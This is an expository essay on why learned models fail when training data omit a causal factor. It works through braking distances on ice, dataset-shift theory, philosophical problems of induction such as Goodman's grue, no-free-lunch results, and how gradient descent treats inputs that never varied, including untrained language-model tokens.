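# Why learned models fail when their training data leave out a causal factor

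## What does it mean for training data to omit a causal factor?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a person supplies examples and an algorithm finds a rule, called a model, that fits them. A model can fail when people use it under different conditions from those in which the examples were gathered. This can happen when a factor that affects the outcome later changes, and the examples never showed its separate effect. For example, a model that learned to predict stopping distances from a summer of dry roads has no examples of ice, so its predictions may be wrong on icy roads.

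Researchers call the wider problem dataset shift or distribution shift. Storkey (2009), in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, introduces it with the example of a camera company that has written pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for other makes. Storkey observes that textbook methods assume either that a model will be used under the same conditions it was developed for or that any difference doesn't matter.

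### Examples, distributions and support

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input, x, with a label, y. The input is whatever the model receives, such as a photograph or a row of sensor readings, and the label is the correct output for that input. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs are close to the labels on average. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the average error on the training examples (the empirical risk) from the average error over everything the model could encounter (the true risk). With enough examples, the empirical risk approaches the true risk, but only if the examples and the later cases come from the same process.

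The training distribution is the process that produced the examples, described by how probable it makes each pair of input and label. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents are in distribution, while requests from ordinary users are out of distribution because their phrasing is more colloquial and their word frequencies differ. Arjovsky applies "out of distribution" to any statistical difference, but when a cause is missing from the data, it is more useful to reserve the term for inputs or conditions that the training process would never, or almost never, produce.

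The support of the training distribution is the set of inputs that the training process can produce. More exactly, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define a point as belonging to the support if every open region around it has a probability above zero. Outside the support, any value of P(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, is consistent with the training distribution. More examples from the same process do not change this. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) applies this to medicine, where even a model with a large training set is vulnerable if the place where it is used differs from the place where it was trained.

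### Three ways to leave a factor out

A causal factor is something in the world that changes the outcome when it changes and all else stays the same. For a braking car the causal factors fit in one line, which Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola (2022), in *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces*, derive from energy. A car of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy mv²/2. The tyres resist with a force μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The car stops when that force, acting over a distance d, has used up the energy, so

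d = v² / (2μg).

The mass cancels, so the stopping distance depends on speed and friction. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs about 29 m to stop on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and about 204 m on ice with μ = 0.1.

The value for ice is approximate. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola put dry asphalt at 0.80 ± 0.10 and hard ice near 0.20. *Tire/Ice Friction Values* (1996) lists 0.10 as the value usually given for ice, and reports large variation across three winters of tests. The braking distances at 20 km/h in *Safe Driving Distance and Speed for Collision Avoidance in Connected Vehicles*, 15.7 m on an icy road and 1.7 m on dry asphalt, also imply a value of about 0.1 for ice. Even with μ = 0.2, the car in the example would still need 102 m.

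Suppose someone collects braking records to train a model. Friction is an omitted factor if it never varies in the records, varies only together with another factor, or varies over only part of its range.

The simplest case is a factor that never varies in the data. If every drive takes place on dry road with μ = 0.7, the records determine 1/(2μg), about 0.073, very accurately, but they contain no evidence that it depends on anything.

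In the second case, friction varies, but always together with another factor. For example, a fleet might put on winter tyres the day the roads freeze and take them off the day the roads thaw. Its records would contain long stops on ice with winter tyres and short stops on dry road with summer tyres, so nobody could tell from them how much of the difference comes from the surface and how much from the tyres. A car on ice with summer tyres would lie outside the support, even though ice and summer tyres each appear in the records many times. Weaker correlations of this kind are common in real measurements. According to the road-design text of the US highway officials' association (AASHTO, 1994), the friction coefficient falls as the initial speed rises. High-speed stops therefore tend to be low-friction stops too.

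Partial coverage is harder to spot, because friction's effect is visible in the records. Suppose they run from μ = 0.8 down to μ = 0.5. The distance at 20 m/s then grows from about 25 m to 41 m, and a straight line through those two points gives only 61 m at μ = 0.1. The true distance is much longer, because it rises more and more steeply as μ falls below 0.5.

A single data set can leave out factors in several ways, and whether a factor counts as omitted depends on the question. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) collected about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow and ice to train a detector of slippery surfaces, described in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*. All of the data came from one type of electric car on winter tyres, mostly in mild driving. They left out wet roads, partly because they had no way to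 measure the thickness of the water film. That may be a sensible choice for a first detector, but anyone who reused the data to learn stopping distances would have only one type of tyre, a gap in the middle of the friction range and very few hard stops.

### Factors that no input records

An unrecorded factor is a causal factor about which the model receives no input, whether or not it varied in the training data. Friction is often unrecorded. Ojala (2026) reports in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that on-board sensors can generally reveal the available friction only when the tyres are near the limit of their grip, which ordinary driving seldom reaches. Present emergency-braking systems therefore assume a value for friction. According to Hariharan and colleagues, these systems calculate the time to collision from the two vehicles' speeds and the distance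 between them, and assume the friction of a dry road to avoid false alarms.

Suppose a model predicts braking distance from speed alone and is trained only on dry-road data. It learns d = 0.073v² and predicts 29 m at 20 m/s. On ice, it still predicts 29 m at that speed, because a fixed rule gives the same output for the same input. The actual distance on ice is 204 m, so the model's error rises from zero to 175 m.

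The second model also has an input s for the road surface, equal to 0 on dry road and 1 on ice. Throughout training s was 0. Every rule of the form

d = 0.073v² (1 + cs)

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the number c. With c = 0 the output on ice is 29 m, with c = 6 it is the correct 204 m, and with c = −0.5 it is 15 m, which would make ice better than dry asphalt. The stopping distance on ice is therefore underdetermined: several rules that fit the training data equally well give different answers. This model may carry on as before when ice appears, or its output may jump, and its training error gives no hint which. Philosophers know the same gap from stock examples about emeralds and a farmyard chicken, and in a neural network the outcome depends partly on what training does to the weights on an input that never moves. Arjovsky's general verdict is blunt. Without assumptions about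 the task, generalisation out of distribution is an unsolvable problem.

If the training data include some ice, the surface input matters for another reason. The table shows what each model outputs at 20 m/s when it fits its data as well as its inputs allow.

| Training data at 20 m/s | Surface input | Output on dry road | Output on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry only | No | 29 m | 29 m |
| Dry only | Yes | 29 m | Underdetermined |
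| 95% dry, 5% ice | No | 38 m | 38 m |
| 95% dry, 5% ice | Yes | 29 m | 204 m |

In the third row, friction varied freely, so the data did not omit it. The model cannot distinguish the two surfaces, so it outputs an average.

The line between recorded and unrecorded factors is less sharp in practice than in the table, because other signals can carry traces of an unrecorded factor. Hariharan and colleagues tested whether wheel speeds, accelerations and similar readings reveal the road surface while a car is cruising. Their better model, an ensemble of decision trees, correctly identified 92% of the slippery stretches in its test set and 98% of the others. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because overlapping stretches of the same drive could fall into both the training and test sets. For entirely new drives, they report only qualitative results. Still, a model in a car without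 a friction sensor may get some information about friction from other readings, and its behaviour can then change on ice.

### Old mechanisms in new proportions

The 38 m in the table comes from a formula that explains a good deal of what people call shift. Let z stand for the factor that the model has no input about, here the road surface. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

P(y | x) is the average of P(y | x, z) over the values of z, with each value weighted by P(z | x), how often it occurs with that x. P(y | x, z) is the mechanism, here the physics of braking, and P(z | x) is the mix of conditions. At 20 m/s, the braking distance is 29 m on a dry road and 204 m on ice. If 5% of the drives at that speed are on ice, the average is 0.95 × 29 + 0.05 × 204, or about 38 m, which is too long for the dry road and far too short for the icy one.

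If a hard winter raises the share of ice at that speed to 40%, the average distance rises to 99 m. An analyst who had only records of speed and distance would conclude that the rule linking them had changed, although every car still brakes exactly as before. Storkey calls this source component shift and suspects that it may be the most common form of dataset shift. In one of his examples, a product comes from several factories, and each factory's share varies with the retailer's supply chain. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the same pattern as sub-population shift, in which the component distributions stay the same but their weights change.

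The mix also depends on x, which can reverse the apparent effect of x. Suppose drivers do 20 m/s on dry road and slow to 10 m/s on ice, and stop in 29 m and 51 m respectively. In the pooled records the slower cars need more room to stop, although on either surface alone they need less. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in a small experiment with a hidden variable whose average differed between environments. The outcome rose with the input within each environment, but a linear regression on the input alone, fitted across all the environments, had a negative slope.

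Covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often each input occurs, while P(y | x) stays the same. In Storkey's example, a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the cancer risk associated with any given smoking habit.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now goes with different outcomes. The hard winter is an example in which P(y | x) changes only because P(z | x) does, while P(y | x, z) stays the same.

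Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which variables were recorded. If the model has surface as an input, the hard winter is only a covariate shift, because icy inputs become more frequent but each combination of speed and surface still goes with the same distance. Reddy and colleagues argue more generally that when an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the outcome, a shift in that variable can produce covariate shift and concept shift at once, even though the joint distribution of inputs and outcome for any given value of it stays fixed. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) similarly finds that hidden confounding makes the best linear model depend on the environment, and that only covariate shift remains without the confounding. Worn brakes are a real change of mechanism, but they could change records of speed and distance in much the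 same way as a hard winter.

When a model trained only on dry roads encounters ice, the change does not fit neatly under covariate shift or concept shift, even if the model receives the road surface as an input. The frequency of inputs has changed, as in covariate shift, but covariate shift also requires P(y | x) to stay the same, and the training distribution did not define it for ice. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A person knows that a cartoon cat is a cat, but that knowledge comes from outside the photographs. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition of concept shift fails whenever new inputs fall outside the training support. Their replacement pairs new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compares the labels of each pair. This requires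 labels from the new conditions, so it can measure the change after somebody has braked on ice but cannot predict the stopping distance beforehand.

The phrase "out of distribution" also doesn't identify what changed. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make this point about programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards. They distinguish five parts of the interaction that can change, including the starting situation, what the program observes and how the world responds to its actions. In published benchmarks and in their own tests in small simulated grids, no single method did best under every kind of change, and the ranking of the methods depended on which part had changed.

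## Why can the data not settle what the factor will do?

Records of braking on dry roads fit the rule d = 0.073v²(1 + cs) for any value of c, so they can't determine the stopping distance on ice. Philosophers described this problem long before anyone trained a model. Their examples leave out different things: a hidden property, another person's plans, a bird's ancestry, and in one case a factor that has no effect.

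### Bread, a chicken and swans

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume observes that people can see the colour of bread and feel its weight, but cannot perceive the "secret powers" that make it nourishing. These powers are therefore an unrecorded factor. People expect the next loaf to nourish them because it looks and feels like earlier loaves. Yet the powers could change while the look and feel stayed the same, and Hume remarks that this does happen with some objects.

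The expectation depends on the premise that the future will resemble the past, which later philosophers call the uniformity of nature. Hume argues that logic cannot prove this premise, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. For example, anyone can imagine something that falls from the clouds like snow but tastes of salt. He argues that experience cannot prove it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it. Bertrand Russell's *On Induction*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), considers the objection that the future has always turned out to resemble the past. Russell answers that people have experience only of "past futures", and that whether future futures will be like them is the point in dispute.

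In the same chapter, Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. The chicken's experience leaves out a cause, the man's purpose. A man who kept the bird for its eggs would have gone on feeding it. The purpose never varied during the chicken's life, and the chicken had no sign of it. Russell concludes that the chicken needed a subtler idea of how nature is uniform. His example is the rule that unsupported bodies in air fall, to which balloons are an exception. The laws of motion and gravitation cover both stones and balloons because they take account of the weight of the air a body displaces, which the simpler rule omits.

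Someone who had seen a great many white swans could likewise conclude that all swans were probably white. But Australia has a black species. European observers had seen several species, all white, so their data included some of the variation in ancestry, which accounts for the difference in colour, but not its full range. Russell thinks their reasoning may have been perfectly sound, because a probability is always relative to some body of data. He adds that anyone who knew how much colour varies within many animal species would have had a reason for caution. That knowledge comes from studying other animals, and seeing more white swans would not have provided it.

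A formula due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts a number on the chicken's confidence. Suppose the chicken gets food each day with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other days, and that before the first day every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n feedings in n days, the probability of another is

∫₀¹ pⁿ⁺¹ dp / ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

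After 99 feedings this comes to 100/101, or about 99%. If the man kills the bird on day 100, its confidence is highest the day before. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of a constant p is wrong because it rules out a plan that ends on a particular day.

A different assumption gives a very different probability after the same 99 feedings. Suppose that all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of fed and unfed days are equally probable, instead of all values of p. Only two of these sequences begin with 99 feedings, and they differ on the last day, so the probability of food on day 100 is one half. It would be one half after any other history too. George Boole made this point in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021, *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*). Both calculations treat the possibilities as equally probable but divide them up differently, and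 the feedings provide no evidence about which division is right.

### Equal fit means equal likelihood

The algebra behind these examples is short. Let x stand for the inputs that varied in training and z for a factor that was always 0. If a rule f(x) fits all the training data, then so does

f(x) + z·g(x)

for any function g whatever, because the second term is zero in every training example. In the braking case f(x) is 0.073v², and choosing g(x) = 0.073cv² gives the family of rules with the free number c. But g could depend on speed in any other way as well, so even the shape of the curve on ice is open.

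The same method works when the data omit a factor in other ways. If z always equalled some other factor w, as ice went with winter tyres in the fleet's records, one can add (z − w)·g(x) to the model without changing its fit to the data. This can shift any amount of the effect from the road surface to the tyres. In the often-told story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather, the tanks and the weather coincided in the same way. If z varied over only part of its range, one can add any function that is zero within that part and nonzero outside it.

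Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the rival rules in a small closed world. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19, as hours do at 12 on a clock. The data consist of three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. What does 0 go to? About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers, about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But

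f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits too, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it sends 0 to 9. A fourth observation would eliminate most of the rivals at that point. For an omitted factor that remedy is missing, since every further example from the same process has z = 0 again.

Bayes' rule expresses the result in terms of belief. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the data, and for two hypotheses A and B

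odds after the data = odds before the data × (likelihood of A / likelihood of B).

Two rules that make the same prediction for every training input have the same likelihood, even if the measurements are noisy. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the data do not change the odds between them. After a million dry stops, a learner has the same preference between c = 0 and c = 6 as it had before the first.

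### Grue

Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). According to *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026), he added to Hume the point that the respects in which the future resembles the past are a choice, which induction does not justify. To show this, he invented the colour word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

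In a world where all emeralds are grue, people happen to find all the green ones before t, and the ones they find later have been blue all along. Readers often suppose that grue emeralds change colour at t, but Chow quotes the original wording in *Goodman's original definition of grue* to show that they do not.

Suppose someone begins with odds of 99 to 1 for green over grue and then, before t, examines 1,000 emeralds, all of them green. That result had a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the odds are still 99 to 1. But the emeralds can make both hypotheses more probable by ruling out others. Suppose the person had also given a 50% probability to a third hypothesis, that each emerald is green or blue at random with equal chances, which left 49.5% for green and 0.5% for grue. Under the third hypothesis, 1,000 green emeralds in a row have a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its probability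 falls almost to zero, and those of green and grue double to 99% and 1%. *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (Norton, 2004) describes this Bayesian treatment, in which the evidence raises the probability of both hypotheses and grue stays improbable only because it began that way.

The factor missing from the emerald data is the date of first examination, since every example so far comes from before t. Unlike the man's purpose in the chicken's case, this date is not usually a cause. Corfield says in *Projection and Projectability* that people are confident in green because they know from mineralogy and optics that an emerald's colour has no conceivable connection with when someone first looks at it.

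A date can still stand in for an omitted cause. Lecture slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society give an example from chemistry. Xenon gas had failed to react in every test until 23 March 1962, when, at about seven in the evening, Neil Bartlett combined it with platinum hexafluoride and it reacted. The slides introduce the word "inertactive" for a substance that fails to react in tests before that date and reacts in tests from then on. All the earlier evidence that xenon was inert was equally good evidence that it was inertactive. The omitted factor was the reagent, not the date, so a chemist in 1961 would have been right to dismiss "inertactive" but still wrong to conclude that xenon was inert.

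### Replies to the riddle

Most people first object that the definition of grue mentions a date and the definition of green doesn't. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to things not examined before t if they are green. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would have to mention the date to define green, as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

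Goodman's solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used the word in many successful predictions. Corfield tests this with counterexamples. In one, an emeraphire is an emerald if someone observes it before t and a sapphire otherwise. "All emeraphires are grue" is then true, although neither word has any history. In another, "all leaves observed this year are green" uses an entrenched word and fits every observation from May to July, but nobody expects it to hold in November. Entrenchment summarises how well a word has worked in past conditions. It doesn't help with ice, because speed, distance and road surface are all well-entrenched terms and the dispute is over the number c.

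Ebtekar and colleagues argue that simplicity, which many scientists would cite in choosing the shorter of f₁ and f₂, depends on the language of description when it is measured by length. Any set of prior preferences counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, namely one that gives short names to the favoured rules. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, gives an extreme example. If we define a single quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all the laws of a theory hold, we can write the whole theory, however complicated, as Ξ = 0.

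Scorzato proposes to block such tricks by restricting the basic terms to things that people can measure directly. A direct measurement yields a central value and one connected range of error. Near the date t, an observer with a clock and a colour meter gets one small range for the emerald's colour and the time. Translated into grue and bleen, that range splits into two separate pieces, because the observer cannot tell whether t has passed. So grue is not directly measurable, and a theory that uses it must also define it in measurable terms, which makes the theory longer. This distinguishes green from grue, but it does not help the braking model, because people can measure friction as directly as speed. The shortest rule that fits the dry-road data is still the one with c = 0, which is wrong on ice. Scorzato aims only to describe how scientists choose between theories and does not expect to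 prove that their choices will succeed.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why statistical theory about simplicity does not settle what an omitted factor will do. The relevant theorem is about the simplicity of the whole class of rules from which a learner may choose. If that class is limited enough, a rule's error on the training data is probably close to its true error. The theorem does not identify which limited class contains a good rule. Ebtekar and colleagues construct a class around f₂ that has 361 members, as many as the class of straight-line rules that contains f₁. Modern neural networks choose from enormous classes, and explanations of their success tend to appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual rule that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with good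 predictions. The theorem about classes also requires training examples and new cases to come from the same distribution. They call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, and it fails when an omitted factor changes.

Another reply is based on how the examples were sampled. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, define two ideal conditions: sampling is random, so that every group of n emeralds has the same chance of being the sample, and the choice of sample does not alter the emeralds. If all 1,000 emeralds in such a sample are green, nearly all the others probably are too. The same inference is unreliable for grue, since a sampled emerald is grue partly because it was sampled. If it had been left out, it would still have been green, and therefore not grue.

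This reply seems the most useful for someone who works with data, because it replaces a debate about words with a question about sampling. It also shows the limit of the replies, since a summer of dry-road drives is not a random sample of all drives when icy drives had no chance of being included.

Norton instead attacks the symmetry between green and grue. He says that people already knew any pattern can continue in many ways, and that Goodman's new contribution was to argue that no account of induction could ever choose between green and grue. Goodman's reason was that the two pairs of definitions mirror each other perfectly, so anything in favour of one has a counterpart in favour of the other. Norton replies that other facts ordinarily break the symmetry. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, but no such regularity holds for grue-like properties,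 and an account of induction may use that fact.

An opponent could rewrite that fact in grue-like terms too, and then the rest of science, until no fact remained to break the symmetry. Norton argues that the two complete descriptions would then very probably describe the same world. He compares this to a universe in which all lengths and times double overnight and all masses halve. Light from an emerald falls from 550 to 275 terahertz, which would normally be infrared, but every prism and colour chart changes to match. If we ignore gravity, no experiment could reveal the change, so the two sides have nothing to disagree about.

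The argument works against the claim that no account of induction could ever favour green. It does not solve the older problem, as Norton acknowledges. Someone can always ask how people know that gems of one type share a colour, and the answer depends on further inductions in gemology and chemistry. An omitted factor such as ice belongs to the older problem. The rules with c = 0 and c = 6 put the car at positions 175 m apart on the same tape measure, so they describe different worlds, and only a fact about ice can decide between them.

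### Projectability and dataset shift

Philosophers call a property projectable if it is reasonable to extend a regularity about it from observed cases to new ones. Corfield, writing in the same volume as Storkey, connects this idea with dataset shift. Time and place are always possible inputs to a model, but people usually leave them out. If they are included, applying any model tomorrow or in another town is a case of covariate shift, because those values of time and place never occurred in training. Leaving an input out amounts to judging that it makes no difference.

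Corfield illustrates how many judgements about what matters go into a data set. A well-known collection of handwritten digits keeps the images but leaves out who wrote each digit, when, where and with what. In another example, the top left pixel of the image is dark in 80% of the training examples but only 20% of the test examples. Most people would not worry about this difference, because they know how digits work and see no way for that pixel to matter. They would be much less confident if the same numbers came with meaningless labels. A model that receives only the numbers lacks this background knowledge for every input.

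These judgements depend heavily on knowledge of causes. If the first 20 animals of a new species all have a bald patch in their fur, a zoologist will suspect a local skin disease rather than list the patch as a mark of the species. Corfield adds that people who believe they have identified the causes of an outcome are more willing to trust a model where the other variables are distributed differently. That trust is justified only if they have identified all the relevant causes, and someone with only dry-road records would identify only speed.

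### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer expressed Hume's doubt mathematically. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the result with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. A learner is any fixed rule for predicting each morning's bowl from the earlier ones. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every learner has an expected error rate of one half, so a learner that expects more of the same does no better than one that always expects a change.

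Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This conclusion is weak because the average treats all histories as equally probable. That means assuming each new bowl is a fair coin toss whatever came before, the same assumption that kept the chicken's probability at one half for ever. Critics whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite call this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that anyone who favours an algorithm must first show that the real distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the burden is on Wolpert, because he has given no good reason to weight all situations equally.

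This dispute hardly matters for an omitted factor, because a weaker statement holds without any averaging. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In the braking example, if s = 1 marks ice, a learner that returns c = 6 is right and one that returns c = 0 is badly wrong. If s = 1 instead marks red asphalt with the same grip as black, c = 0 is right and c = 6 is badly wrong. The training data are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those data can be right in both.

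Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies when a learner tries to acquire the right assumptions from earlier problems. If every sequence of problems is equally probable, past problems carry no information about the next. They illustrate this with a vast imaginary population of evolving creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 numbers to the 19 numbers. A creature survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those numbers. But if the original population contained every function equally often, only one survivor in 19 will give the right output for a new input on day four. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if some functions were more common than others to begin with, for example because simple circuits form more easily than complicated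 ones.

### Does this make generalisation hopeless?

Hume wrote that as an agent he was "quite satisfied" to rely on experience, and that he wanted to know only what the reliance was founded on. The mathematics supports the same distinction between relying on experience and justifying that reliance. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses a learner's performance as a sum over all possible target rules, which is large when the learner favours the rules that actually occur. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that a preference for low complexity is enough for learning when the data also have low complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reach a similar conclusion for a world with a general bias towards structure. In each case, learning works if the world has the kind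 of structure the learner favours, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that the world lacks such structure.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest viewing many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions that a person supplies for the task. We can reasonably expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible given those assumptions, and learning theory often proves that it does.

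In the braking case, a modeller who knows the braking formula and looks up the friction of ice can predict the right distance without any records of driving on ice. That knowledge came from experiments on other objects, so using it for this car assumes that the same law holds. A modeller who knew only that ice multiplies the dry distance by a fixed number c could find c from one stop on ice. Without the formula or a stop on ice, the prediction depends on which of the functions that fit the data the learning algorithm tends to pick, and for neural networks it takes experiments to find that out.

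## What does a trained network do with an input that never varied?

A model with three adjustable numbers is enough to show how training arrives at one of the many rules that fit the data. Let x be an input that varied in training and z a factor that did not. The model predicts

ŷ = ax + wz + b,

where the weights a and w set how strongly the output responds to each input, and the intercept b is a constant. Gradient descent starts from some initial values, usually small random numbers for the weights, and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that reduces the error. If training minimises ½(ŷ − y)², where y is the correct output, each step for w is

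w ← w − η(ŷ − y)z.

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times its input. The step for b is the same but without the factor z.

### An input that is always 0

If z is 0 in every training example, the error times the input is also 0, so the weight w keeps its random starting value throughout training. Suppose that value is 0.8. It has no effect on the training error, because wz is always 0, but if z later becomes 10, the output shifts by 8. If the starting value had been −0.8, the output would have shifted by −8.

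Weight decay removes most of this leftover effect. It is a common form of regularisation, which means a penalty or procedure that favours small weights or simple functions. At each step it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. The data keep pushing useful weights back up, but nothing pushes w, so after T steps

w_T = w₀(1 − ηλ)ᵀ.

With ηλ = 0.001, a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.29 after 1,000 steps and to 0.00004 after 10,000. Changing z from 0 to 10 then shifts the output by 2.9 in the first case and by 0.0004 in the second. After long training, the factor has almost no effect on the model's output, although the training data contain no evidence that it has no effect in reality.

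The same thing happens in a deep network, because the gradient on any weight attached directly to an input is still multiplied by that input. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves bounds for networks whose training examples leave many directions of the input space unused. If half the directions are unused, half the hidden neurons are active and the starting weights are standard, the bounds put the slope of the output across the unused directions between about 0.35 and 0.71 with high probability, however long training lasts. Under further conditions, a small move in those directions changes the predicted class. The proofs cover networks in which only the first layer learns, but the experiments trained every layer. In one experiment, smaller starting weights made handwritten-digit classifiers harder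 to fool in the unused directions and made almost no difference in the others.

Another remedy is to add random noise to z during training without changing the targets. In the linear model, noise with standard deviation σ multiplies w by 1 − ησ² per step on average, so it works like weight decay. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) reports that such weights shrink slowly and that the noise can reduce accuracy. The noise also creates training examples in which the factor has no effect on the target, when in reality it may have one.

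Released language models contain many inputs of this kind. The models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and each token has its own row of input weights. A token that never appears in the training text is in effect an input that is always 0. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that tokens with little or no training typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a model's list. Such tokens, including the notorious "SolidGoldMagikarp", can make a model produce garbled text.

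Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, examined 251 tokens with near-zero input weights in OLMoE-1B-7B. None of them occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training text. For 250 of them, the row of weights had shrunk to nearly the same length, between 3.2 and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². The model's training schedule implies that weight decay alone would shrink an unused weight by a factor of 200 billion to 530 billion, which agrees with these lengths.

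Among 190 models with separate input and output weights, 67 had near-zero tokens that ordinary text could trigger. None of the 101 models that share one set of weights for both had any. In the models with shared weights, the output calculation gives every token a gradient at every step. But that gradient only trains the model on when to predict the token, so an unused token's effect as an input remains untrained.

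A near-zero weight may be harmless until someone trains the model on the missing input. Most Transformers, the standard type of language model, handle this well because their attention mechanism brings in information from neighbouring tokens. Some newer models instead multiply a summary of the earlier text by a gate, which closes when the current token's weights are near zero. Liu and colleagues found that the gradient can then grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude as it passes back through the layers. Standard training code is meant to scale this gradient down, but the number overflows and the code replaces every update from that batch with zero. When they trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, the model lost the updates from 19.8% of the steps. Scaling the input weights' gradients separately solved the problem.

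### An input that is always 1

Suppose that z is always 1, the target is always 3, and there are no other inputs. The model wz + b fits perfectly whenever w + b = 3. Because z is 1, w and b receive the same gradient. If both start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, each goes to 0.3, then 0.54, then 0.73, and eventually settles at 1.5. The trained model predicts 1.5 when z is 0 and 16.5 when z is 10.

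Since w and b always take equal steps, the difference between them never changes. If w starts at 0.8 and b at 0, they end at 1.9 and 1.1, and the prediction at z = 10 becomes 20.1. The starting values therefore affect the trained model, as they did when z was always 0.

Even the unit of measurement affects the model's predictions. For a constant input of size c, gradient descent from zero ends at w = 3c/(1 + c²) and b = 3/(1 + c²). If the input is a length that is always 1 cm in the training data, measuring it in centimetres gives c = 1, and the model predicts 1.5 when the length drops to zero. Measuring it in millimetres gives c = 10, and the model predicts 0.03.

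A penalty on the weight alone gives w = 0 and b = 3, so the model predicts 3 everywhere. A small penalty on both w and b leaves each near 1.5, because an equal split has the smallest sum of squares (4.5, compared with 9 for 0 and 3). The prediction at z = 10 is still about 16.5. Whether the prediction stays constant or changes sharply with z can therefore depend on whether the software applies weight decay to intercepts.

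A standard model of epidemics has the same weakness. It gives the number of infected people, I, a growth rate of

βS/N − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission, S/N is the share of the population still susceptible and D is how long people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic S/N is close to 1, so the case counts determine only β − 1/D. With β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 they grow at the same rate. But the first pair leads to a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of about 4.5%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, fitted this model to simulated early data by gradient descent. Their forecasts varied widely with the value of D from which the fitting started. They note that epidemiologists narrow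 the range with outside evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

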